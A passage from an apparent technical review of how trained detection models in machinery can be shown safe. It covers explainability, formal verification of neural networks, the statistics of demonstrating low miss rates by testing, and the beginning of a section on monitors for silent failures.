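The reply is convincing where a simple sensor can recognise the danger and the machine has room to stop. It is much weaker for a table saw, where a laser scanner cannot tell the operator's hand from the board. Where no conventional safeguard can recognise the hazard, designers must either leave the remaining risk in place or find a way to justify relying on the model.

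## The view that a safety model must be explainable or formally verified

Some engineers and computer scientists would base a safety claim on a trained model, such as a hand detector at a table saw, only if people can explain the model's decisions or prove mathematically that it stays within set limits. They do not consider good test results enough, because the model may have given the right output for the test images for a reason that does not hold in the next workshop.

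### Who makes the demand

*White Paper "Dependable AI"* (2021), a press release from Fraunhofer IPA, the institute that compared the two saw systems, presents a strict version of the demand. Xinyang Wu of IPA argues that when a machine makes a mistake, people must be able to work out why, at least afterwards, so that they can prevent it from happening again. The institute therefore considers black-box models "not directly suited" to safety-critical use unless they have been certified by the correct method. Wu added that there were no standards or standardised tests at the time, so a manufacturer could hardly have used this exception.

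IPA proposed five criteria as a basis for such tests. People must be able to explain every decision the system makes. Developers must formally verify the system before use, and must also test it on large amounts of data, particularly where the system is too large to verify formally. They must measure how uncertain a neural network's decisions are. Somebody must monitor the system in operation and record its inputs and outputs. IPA thus accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof where necessary, but always requires explanations.

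In 2025, KAN asked only that decisions that may affect workers' safety and health be explainable "to a reasonable degree" and in a suitable manner. For a definition, KAN refers to ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terms, which describes explainability roughly as a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand. KAN does not say what degree is reasonable, so a manufacturer could claim that a heat map of the important pixels is enough, and a tester could disagree.

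Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explanations added to a black box afterwards. She wants developers to use interpretable models, which are restricted in form so that people can follow the calculation. An added explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user cannot tell when. Engineers also have to look for faults in two models instead of one.

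Even an explanation that reproduces every output may give the wrong reasons. Rudin shows this with a program that predicts whether offenders will be arrested again, and it also applies to a hand detector. If everyone in the test images wears blue overalls, the rule "report a hand next to every blue cuff" reproduces the outputs of a detector that actually recognises hands by their fingers.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct.

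Rudin's evidence comes mostly from data in which every number has a clear meaning, such as a person's age. Some machinery models also have inputs like this. For example, a model that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from its speed, load and brake temperature could be a short formula that an engineer checks term by term. In a camera image, a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Her argument is therefore strong for predicting stopping distances, where a designer may not need a black box, but much less certain for detecting hands in camera images.

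### What an explanation could reveal

Suppose a manufacturer trains a hand detector on images from a workshop where everyone wears long-sleeved blue overalls, so nearly every hand in the images has a blue cuff beside it. Cuffs vary less in appearance than hands, so the training may produce a model that mainly detects cuffs. The detector passes its tests because the test images come from the same workshop. In summer an operator rolls up their sleeves, and the model misses a hand next to the blade.

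The usual explanation for an image is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output most. The simplest kind measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel:

importance of pixel i = |change in output ÷ change in pixel i|

If the map of a correctly detected hand is brightest on the cuff, testers have reason to suspect, before the saw goes on sale, that the model relies on the sleeve. They can then add tests with, for example, bare forearms, sleeves in other colours and an empty overall lying on the table. After an accident, an investigator with the same suspicion could find the cause, and the manufacturer could collect images that address it.

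Explanations help developers, testers and investigators rather than the operator, who cannot read one while a hand is slipping towards the blade. A tester could also find the fault without an explanation by trying bare arms, but somebody would have to think of trying them, as well as watches, bandages, shadows and everything else that might matter. Explanations are attractive because they might point to a cause nobody had thought of.

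### Tests of explanation methods

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for saliency maps. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which erases everything the network has learned. A map that depends on that learning should then look quite different. Some methods did produce different maps, but others produced nearly the same map as before. Such a method could outline a hand for a network that cannot detect hands. In 2022 Adebayo and other colleagues warned that explanations may fail to reveal a misleading feature if the user does not already know what it is.

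An experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) closely resembles the sleeve example. The researchers trained a model to distinguish sheep from cows using images in which an artificial patch marked the sheep. The model learned to rely on the patch and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. A saliency map of a misclassified sheep could not reveal the reason, because the patch was not in the picture. The researchers found the reason by searching for the training images that most influenced the decision, which were images of sheep with the patch.

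An investigator of the saw accident would face the same difficulty, because the image from the accident shows a bare arm and a map of that image cannot highlight a sleeve that isn't there. The investigator would need either the training images or maps of earlier, correct detections, so a manufacturer that has deleted the training images may never find the cause.

Explanations did better where the misleading feature was present in the input. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech recordings so that an emotion-recognition model would learn to rely on them. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The explanations also gave a cough some weight in a model trained on the original recordings. A highlighted cuff would therefore be a reason to run more tests, but would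 not by itself show that the detector is faulty.

In both experiments, the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for. People who don't know this may learn little from a map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that even maps faithful to the model gave users no useful information when the decisive parts of the image looked alike in different classes. This is probably because a map shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. A bright spot at the wrist could mean the cuff, the outline of the wrist or the contrast between skin and cloth. A map may also highlight the wrong thing. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how informative it is for the task, so a map might highlight a bright blue cuff even if the detector is sound.

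Other research measures whether people like the explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether each map told them enough to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the result. These ratings are the wrong measure for a safety tester, who needs a map that makes people distrust the sleeve detector.

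### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a map. A computer program proves a statement about the network's output for a whole set of inputs, including ones nobody has tested. The most common statement is local robustness, which means that the output stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

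Here x is the given image, f is the model's output, such as "hand" or "no hand", and ε is the largest permitted change. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each may stay the same or rise or fall by one brightness step, the set contains up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to test individually, but a single proof can cover the whole set.

The program calculates the range of outputs that the permitted inputs can produce. Suppose a tiny model has two inputs, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, and reports a hand when 2a − b is above zero. The lowest possible value of 2a − b is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the model reports a hand for every permitted input.

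Such ranges become wider than they should be as the program carries them through the many layers of a deep network. If one neuron outputs a value a between 0.4 and 0.6, and another outputs half of a, the difference between them is 0.2 to 0.3. A program that treats the two neurons separately calculates 0.1 to 0.4. After many layers, the range may include both "hand" and "no hand", which proves nothing. The program then divides the set of inputs into smaller parts and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. The best current tools use refined versions of this method, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

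At the saw, a proof of local robustness would mean that if the model detects the hand in one image, it will still detect it when the camera adds slight noise. The proof does not cover the same hand in a grey glove or half hidden by a board, because those images differ from the original by far more than ε. If the model misses the hand in the original image, the proof guarantees that it also misses it in every image within ε of it. The sleeve detector could pass too, since it may be robust around every image that shows a sleeve. Even a better verification program could not prove that the model detects every hand, because the proof would need a complete specification of a hand, which nobody can write.

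Researchers have tried to verify models against more realistic changes than noise. One set of tasks in the competition involves slight camera movements on indoor robots, and the leading tools solved nearly all of them in 2025. But the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres in either direction, and the camera on a working saw probably vibrates more than that. At that size, covering one centimetre of movement along a single line would take 500 proofs for each scene.

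Proofs can cover much more when a model has only a few inputs with clear meanings. The competition's clearest example is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can specify a range of situations and the advice the networks must give in them. For a factory vehicle, a similar statement might be that the trained controller always brakes when an obstacle is less than 3 metres away, at every permitted speed and load. This proof would be valuable, but it would depend on an accurate distance measurement. If a trained detector supplies the distance and misses a person, the vehicle can hit that person even though the proof is correct.

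### How large a network the tools can handle

Each task in the VNN-COMP competition gives a tool a neural network and a statement about it to prove or refute within a time limit. The largest network listed for the latest round has 138 million parameters, the same as a year earlier (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tool α,β-CROWN won both rounds. Its 2025 results show that difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters.

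| Network | Parameters | Input values | Tasks decided in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

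The tool decided every task for VGG16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers contain more complicated calculations, and the people who set the transformer tasks had removed the easy ones. Some of the VGG16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, which probably makes them easier.

The transformers also show that a developer may have to give up accuracy to get a proof. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and the models classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. A proof that the output stays the same is of little use if the output is wrong that often.

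The tasks closest to detecting people use a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector. A verification tool has to prove that the detector still finds the object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN decided 61 of the 72 tasks, and another tool decided 71. But the images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and a full HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels.

The proof programs can also be wrong. In 2025 the competition included 50 tasks with false statements to catch faulty programs. One program reported that it had proved 18 of them, and another reported 12. In 2026 two developers took second place with a program they had created using an AI coding assistant, which is another reason to check the results independently. Kaulen and colleagues hope that programs will eventually have to supply proofs that others can check.

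Rounding causes a further problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that many tools assume exact arithmetic. Real computers round their results, so an image close to the boundary between two outputs can fall on either side depending on the hardware. A manufacturer would therefore have to make sure the proof also holds for the controller inside the saw.

### Whether accuracy in use matters more

People who judge a model by its results, as London does in medicine, reply that workers need a detector that finds their hands, whether or not anyone can explain how it does so. If a black box misses 1 hand in 10,000 and an interpretable model misses 1 in 1,000, requiring the interpretable model would mean ten times as many misses. Explaining the black box would not by itself prevent any misses, and a plausible but false explanation could persuade a tester to approve a dangerous saw.

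This reply depends on the measured miss rate also holding in use. For the sleeve detector, the figure of 1 in 10,000 might apply only to people in long sleeves. If one hand in ten belongs to somebody with bare arms, and the model misses half of those, it misses 1 hand in 20 overall, which is fifty times the interpretable model's rate. Supporters of explanations are right that tests with images from the same workshop cannot expose this fault, but tests with bare arms would, without any explanation of the model. The remaining dispute is whether explanations lead testers to faults that they would miss if they spent the same time on more tests.

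The evidence so far supports using explanations to look for faults, but not accepting a model because it has an explanation. IPA's proposed rule that every decision needs an explanation would still have allowed the sleeve detector if its maps had looked convincing. KAN's softer wording is easier to defend, provided that testers use the explanation to choose further tests. Formal proof is a sensible requirement for small controllers with a few measured inputs. For camera systems, requiring proof would currently exclude nearly every useful detector, or the proof would cover only slight changes to known images.

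An experiment could largely settle the dispute about explanations. Researchers would plant faults like the sleeve in half of a set of hand detectors and give the whole set to professional testers, without telling them which detectors were faulty or how. All the testers would have the same number of hours, but only half would receive explanations. If those testers found clearly more faults without rejecting more of the sound detectors, there would be a good case for making explanations compulsory. Otherwise, manufacturers should spend the time on testing. The decisive result for formal verification would be a proof that covers the gloves, sleeves and hand positions that occur at a real saw, for a detector that misses no more hands than the best unverified one.

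## How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

Neither explanations nor formal proofs can yet establish how often a hand detector will miss a hand at a real saw, so anyone who wants to rely on one needs test results. The accident insurers doubt that tests can be enough for a safety function, while supporters of the performance-based approach would accept thorough tests. Part of this disagreement is statistical, because a test of a given size can rule out only failure rates above a certain level.

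### What a run without a miss proves

Suppose a detector misses each hand with probability p, and testers present n hands to it in independent trials, which means that the result of one trial does not change the odds in the next. The detector finds every hand with probability (1 − p)^n. If it misses 1 hand in 100, it will still get through 100 trials without a miss 37 percent of the time, so such a run proves little. It will get through 300 trials only 5 percent of the time. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the miss rate at which a flawless run would have a probability of just 5 percent:

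(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 hand in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss (exactly 2,995). For 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000.

A 95% confidence level means that one in twenty detectors that miss exactly 1 hand in 1,000 will pass the test by luck. It is not the probability that a particular detector meets the target. Reducing the lucky passes to one in a hundred takes about 4,600 trials without a miss.

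A single miss changes the result considerably. The testers must then look for the miss rate at which the detector would have a 5 percent chance of missing at most one hand:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74 ÷ n

| Misses observed | Upper bound on the miss rate after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
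| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 3.5 in 1,000 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 5.7 in 1,000 | 17,000 |

Testers have to decide on the number of trials before they start. If they see one miss in 3,000 trials and then run another 1,740 to reach the total in the second row, they have given the detector two chances to pass. A detector that misses exactly 1 hand in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

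### From misses to dangerous failures per hour

Performance levels limit dangerous failures per hour, and the same reasoning applies to running time. If machines run for T hours without a dangerous failure, the failure rate is at most 3 ÷ T per hour, again with 95 percent confidence. The upper limit for PL d is one dangerous failure in a million hours. To demonstrate that rate, a manufacturer needs 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 machine-years of running day and night. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, this takes 1,500 machine-years.

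A detector can fail dangerously only when somebody is in danger, so a manufacturer can save time by staging the dangerous situations. To do so, it has to convert between the two measures:

dangerous failures per hour = dangerous approaches per hour × probability of a miss

Suppose a hand comes dangerously close to a saw blade once in every 50 hours of running. If the detector misses 1 hand in 1,000, it fails dangerously 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 times per hour, or twice in 100,000 hours, which is in the range for PL a. PL d would require a miss rate of at most 1 in 20,000, which would take 60,000 flawless trials to demonstrate. Waiting for 60,000 approaches to occur naturally would take the same 3 million hours as before. A test rig that moves an artificial hand towards the blade every ten seconds would finish in a week.

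| Upper limit of | Failure-free hours needed | Machine-years, day and night | Highest permitted miss rate at this saw | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 30,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| PL b | 300,000 | 34 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| PL c | 1 million | 114 | 1 in 6,700 | 20,000 |
| PL d | 3 million | 342 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| PL e | 30 million | 3,420 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

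The last two columns depend heavily on the invented approach rate. In a workshop where a hand comes close five times an hour, PL d would require a miss rate of 1 in 5 million, which would take 15 million flawless trials to demonstrate. A manufacturer rarely knows the approach rate for each customer, so a cautious one would have to base its tests on the busiest and most careless workshop it expects to supply.

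### The classic arguments against relying on tests

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before machinery used neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would typically take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take about 114 years.

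Testing can still take far too long when developers correct each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six corrections. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because faults that rarely cause failures take longer to find.

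Most machinery has less demanding targets. Butler and Finelli use the word "ultrareliability" for fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, and of the five performance levels only PL e lies in that range. They also describe an exception to their argument, which is a system that receives few inputs and can be tested on them quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They consider this of little use for flight control, where a computer processes ten or more inputs a second, but it fits a saw on which hands seldom come close to the blade. They also warn that somebody has to check whether each answer is correct, which applies to the saw too.

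Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the same question by asking how much a run without failures should change an observer's mind. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with each result. For an observer who starts with no opinion, and a system that has run for T hours without a failure:

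probability of no failure in the next t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. An observer who gives it a 50% chance of running a million hours after such a short test must have been almost as confident before the test, so the test added almost nothing to that confidence.

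A manufacturer's good record adds only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded every time in n uses, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successful detectors, that probability is 92 percent, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh fails to meet its target. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

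Nobody tests conventional safety software for 3 million hours either, as supporters of black-box models can fairly point out. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. In practice, engineers rely mainly on careful development. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) calls it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what reliability they could claim for software built by its rules. Conventional software therefore rests on weaker evidence than its safety level suggests, but engineers can also check it against its specification. A hand detector has no complete specification, so the argument for its safety has to rely much more on tests.

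### What cars have shown since 2016

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns cars, and no published equivalent for machinery seems to exist. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the zero-failure rule the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

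Waymo's fleet, which grew out of Google's project, had covered more than 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). A distance that once looked unattainable is therefore attainable, but Waymo accumulated it by carrying passengers on public roads, so the evidence came too late for deciding whether to allow the cars there. The calculation also requires that the system and its use stay the same throughout, as Strigini stresses in an email quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), but Waymo describes substantial changes in where its cars drive.

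Testing can measure the rate of frequent events much sooner than the rate of rare ones. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 86 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference after only 5.4 million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of having none, so even a perfect record in Atlanta could not show whether Waymo has fewer of these crashes. Machine makers can likewise get results sooner by counting missed detections and near misses, which are far more common than amputations.

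### Why the number of tests overstates the evidence

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Tests of camera systems usually violate both assumptions, and the violations nearly always make the system look safer than it is.

Video produces impressive numbers of images that differ very little. Suppose testers film 100 hands moving towards a blade, with 30 images of each movement, and the detector finds the hand in all 3,000 images. If the images were independent, the miss rate would be at most 1 in 1,000. But if the detector can cope with a certain hand in a certain posture, it will probably find that hand in all 30 images. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials the images are worth:

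effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of images per movement, and r is the correlation between results within one movement, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same).

| Correlation within a movement | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
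| 1 | 100 | 3% |

With perfect correlation, the bound is thirty times higher than it would be if the images were independent. Filming at twice the frame rate would double the number of images without adding evidence. The person detector beside the robot arm has the same problem. Its images come from three cameras with different views of one room, so the same person in the same posture may be counted several times.

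Kurzidem and colleagues accept that numbers from tests cannot be enough, because samples and statistical significance are lacking, and suggest adding requirements for general properties. For example, slight noise in an image must not cause more than 0.01 percent new errors. This requirement is sensible, but showing that fewer than 1 image in 10,000 is affected still takes about 30,000 independent images without a new error.

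The mix of test cases matters as much as their number. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 hands in full view and 1 in 100 hands half hidden by a board. If 5 percent of the test hands are half hidden, the overall miss rate in the test is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000

In a workshop that cuts large panels, 40 percent of the hands might be half hidden. The same detector would then miss about 41 in 10,000, nearly seven times as many, although neither the model nor the saw has changed. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software, noting that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another and that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

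A large test can also include very few people from a particular group. If 1 operator in 200 has lost part of a finger, a test with 3,000 randomly chosen hands will include about 15 such hands. If the detector finds all 15, the test shows only that it misses at most 18 percent of such hands. Testers would therefore know little about the risk to these operators, who may well need the protection more than most, even after demonstrating an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating that rate separately for each of 20 groups would take 60,000 trials in total.

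Testers also have to know the right answer for every image, and the people who label the images make mistakes. Suppose 3,000 people appear in a set of test images, and the labellers overlook six who are crouching in the shadows. If the detector overlooks the same six and finds everyone else, it gets a perfect score on 2,994 people. Counting the six misses would raise the upper bound on its miss rate from 1 to about 4 in 1,000. The detector is quite likely to miss the same people as the labellers, because people who are hard for a labeller to see are often hard for a model to see.

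Developers have to start testing again each time they retrain a model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that correcting a fault in conventional software can introduce a new and worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the correction seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure resulting from it. A programmer knows which lines have changed, but retraining can alter every parameter in a network, so a model that has learned to recognise crouching people may have become worse at something else. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, so a successful test is very weak evidence if the manufacturer leaves out the failed ones. If developers test twenty versions that each miss 1 hand in 1,000, and use 3,000 fresh trials for each, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version will pass without a miss.

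### Getting more from limited tests

Testers can correct for an unrepresentative mix with an operational profile, which lists the situations a system will encounter and how often each occurs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, credit the software engineer John Musa with basing reliability assessment on such a profile. For the saw, testers would measure the miss rates for visible and half-hidden hands separately and weight them by how often each situation occurs in a given workshop. If the detector passes 3,000 independent trials in each of the two situations, the bound of 1 in 1,000 holds for any mix of them. The manufacturer then needs twice as many trials but doesn't need to know how often its customers cut large panels. The profile still has to include every situation that affects the detector, and with a black-box model nobody can be sure that it does.

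Another way to save trials is to count knowledge from outside the test. Conservative Bayesian inference does this cautiously. The assessors do not have to describe their prior belief in full. They make one limited statement, such as being 90 percent sure that the detector misses at most 1 hand in 10,000, and the method then assumes the least favourable distribution of beliefs that fits the statement. In this example, the least favourable case is a 90 percent chance of a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10 percent chance of one just above 1 in 1,000. After n trials without a miss, the probability that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 is at least

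0.9 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95 percent after about 830 trials instead of 3,000. If the assessors are only 50 percent sure beforehand, they need about 3,270 trials, so the method saves no trials. The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, which needs its own evidence. Decades of experience with similar relays could provide that evidence for a relay, but it is hard to see what would justify being 90 percent sure that a newly trained detector has a miss rate that other detectors have not been shown to achieve.

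Simulation can supply almost any number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini say that faster computers have removed much of the limit on testing time, but that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that checks the results. A simulator for the saw might generate 3 million artificial images of hands, enough to demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in a million for artificial hands. But if its designers forgot sawdust on the lens, more simulated images would not reveal the failures it causes. If dust covers the lens one day in a thousand and the model then misses every hand, the real miss rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

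CUBICS divides the operating conditions into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and counts hits and misses separately for each, because an overall average can hide differences between them. The estimate for each situation starts from a neutral prior worth two observations, one hit and one miss. Its uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of hits and misses counted in that situation. When it is unclear which situation an observation belongs to, CUBICS divides the observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80 percent probability that a miss happened in fog and a 20 percent probability that it happened in clear weather, it counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather.

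In their paper on automated driving, Herd and colleagues tested the method on a standard object detector, using a large collection of driving images. They chose this collection because its scenes are varied and its images come with information about conditions such as the weather. The third column shows the CUBICS estimate of the share of people the detector found.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
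|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise but doesn't show how the detector performs in fog at dawn, where it found only 5 of 22 people. Those 22 people make up less than a thousandth of the data, so even complete failure in fog would hardly change the average. The estimated detection rate of 25 percent in fog is very uncertain, since 5 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent. Changing the prior from very pessimistic to very optimistic moved the estimate for fog from 22 to 28 percent but barely changed the estimate for clear days.

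CUBICS therefore shows developers where to collect more data or forbid the use of the detector, but it increases the number of tests they need, because each situation needs its own evidence. With six conditions that can each take three values, there are 729 situations, and 3,000 trials in each would add up to about 2.2 million. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth and several other limits. The method treats trials within a situation as independent, although misses may cluster among people in dark clothing at night. It gives a distant person who is hard to see the same weight as someone directly in front of the car. Old results keep their full weight even if the model's performance has drifted since, and the overall estimate leaves out situations that nobody listed.

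### Which levels testing can reach

The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, as Littlewood and Strigini explained in 2011. They were rejecting a common reading of their work, which credits them with a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. For cameras that detect people or hands, the difficulty is finding enough different people and situations to test. The number of repetitions is rarely the obstacle, because a rig can repeat a movement 60,000 times in a week.

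A test with 300 people cannot rule out that the model always fails for 1 person in 100, no matter how often each takes part. Ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 people, and ruling out 1 in 20,000, as PL d requires at the invented saw, would take 60,000. A start-up test like the one on the Altendorf saw eases this problem considerably, because it excludes operators whose hands the model cannot find at all. It does not exclude situations that arise only during the cut.

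A manufacturer can probably arrange between a few hundred and a few thousand trials that differ from one another, enough to demonstrate miss rates between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. For the invented saw, that is enough for PL a, and a well-funded programme might reach PL b. PL c would require 20,000 different trials, which seems barely feasible. Any claim to PL d or PL e would depend mostly on the assumption that the trials were varied and realistic enough, which the trials themselves cannot show. For the driverless vehicle that meets two people an hour, even PL a would require 60,000 encounters without a miss.

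Much weaker evidence is useful for an assistance system. Three hundred independent trials without a miss show that the detector finds at least 99 hands in 100 under the test conditions, and an operator who would otherwise have only a guard, or no guard at all, is clearly better off with the detector. No amount of testing could satisfy IFA's demand for proof that a protective device recognises every hand in every situation, because 3 ÷ n never reaches zero.

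Manufacturers may be able to demonstrate a lower failure rate by collecting evidence while a conventional safeguard protects people. To gather this kind of data, Herd and colleagues propose running a model in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect on the machine. Suppose 300 driverless vehicles rely on laser scanners for safety, and each also carries a trained model that detects people. At two encounters an hour and 4,000 hours a year per vehicle, the fleet would record the 600,000 encounters needed for PL b in three months. Somebody would have to check which of the scanner's stops involved a person and whether the model had detected that person in time. Many of the encounters would also involve the same employees in the same aisles, so they would provide much less evidence than 600,000 independent trials. If the developers retrained the model after its first misses, they would have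 to start counting again.

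## Whether monitors and second channels catch a model's silent errors

A laser scanner can protect people while developers test a model only if the scanner can recognise the hazard. In a production hall, a vehicle can brake for everything in its path. A driverless harvester or excavator that did this would stop for the wheat it has to cut or the earth it has to dig. These machines must distinguish a person from a bush or a pile of soil, which usually takes a trained model. When the model misses somebody, it often gives no sign of the error, which engineers call a silent failure.

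Manufacturers can try to catch silent failures with a monitor that flags unfamiliar images, a model that estimates its own uncertainty, or a second detection channel that works differently from the first. The difficult case for all three is an ordinary-looking image in which the model confidently misses something, such as a person in a straw-coloured jacket kneeling beside a hay bale.

### Driverless machines on farms and building sites

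In its position paper *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), KAN demands that these machines detect people "sufficiently reliably". That includes children and people with impaired abilities, because the public can generally walk into the places where the machines work. KAN does not consider current assistance systems safe enough for this purpose. It wants testers to use adult and child dummies in everyday clothing and in various positions, including standing, kneeling and lying down. The paper does not say how many misses would be acceptable.

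In KAN's magazine issue *Highly-Automated Mobile Machinery* (2025), Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French occupational safety institute, writes that safety scanners cannot cover every situation a moving machine may encounter. He considers it virtually impossible at present for technical measures to allow for all the relevant conditions, such as the ground, light and humidity. Safety therefore still depends heavily on organisational measures, so companies also have to keep the working area largely clear, put up signs and train their staff.

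These measures work better in a warehouse than in a field, because an employer can train tractor drivers but not a child who wanders into the crop. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) sets out operating conditions for a driverless combine harvester and allows people in the field only inside machines. But in one of its scenarios, a person's upper body appears behind the harvested edge of the field.

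The sensors on existing machines also leave some areas uncovered. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a driverless tractor that had a laser scanner and a stereo camera but still had blind spots below its forward sensors, at the sides and at the rear. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) reports that the riskiest case for a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light is a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the robot changes rows.

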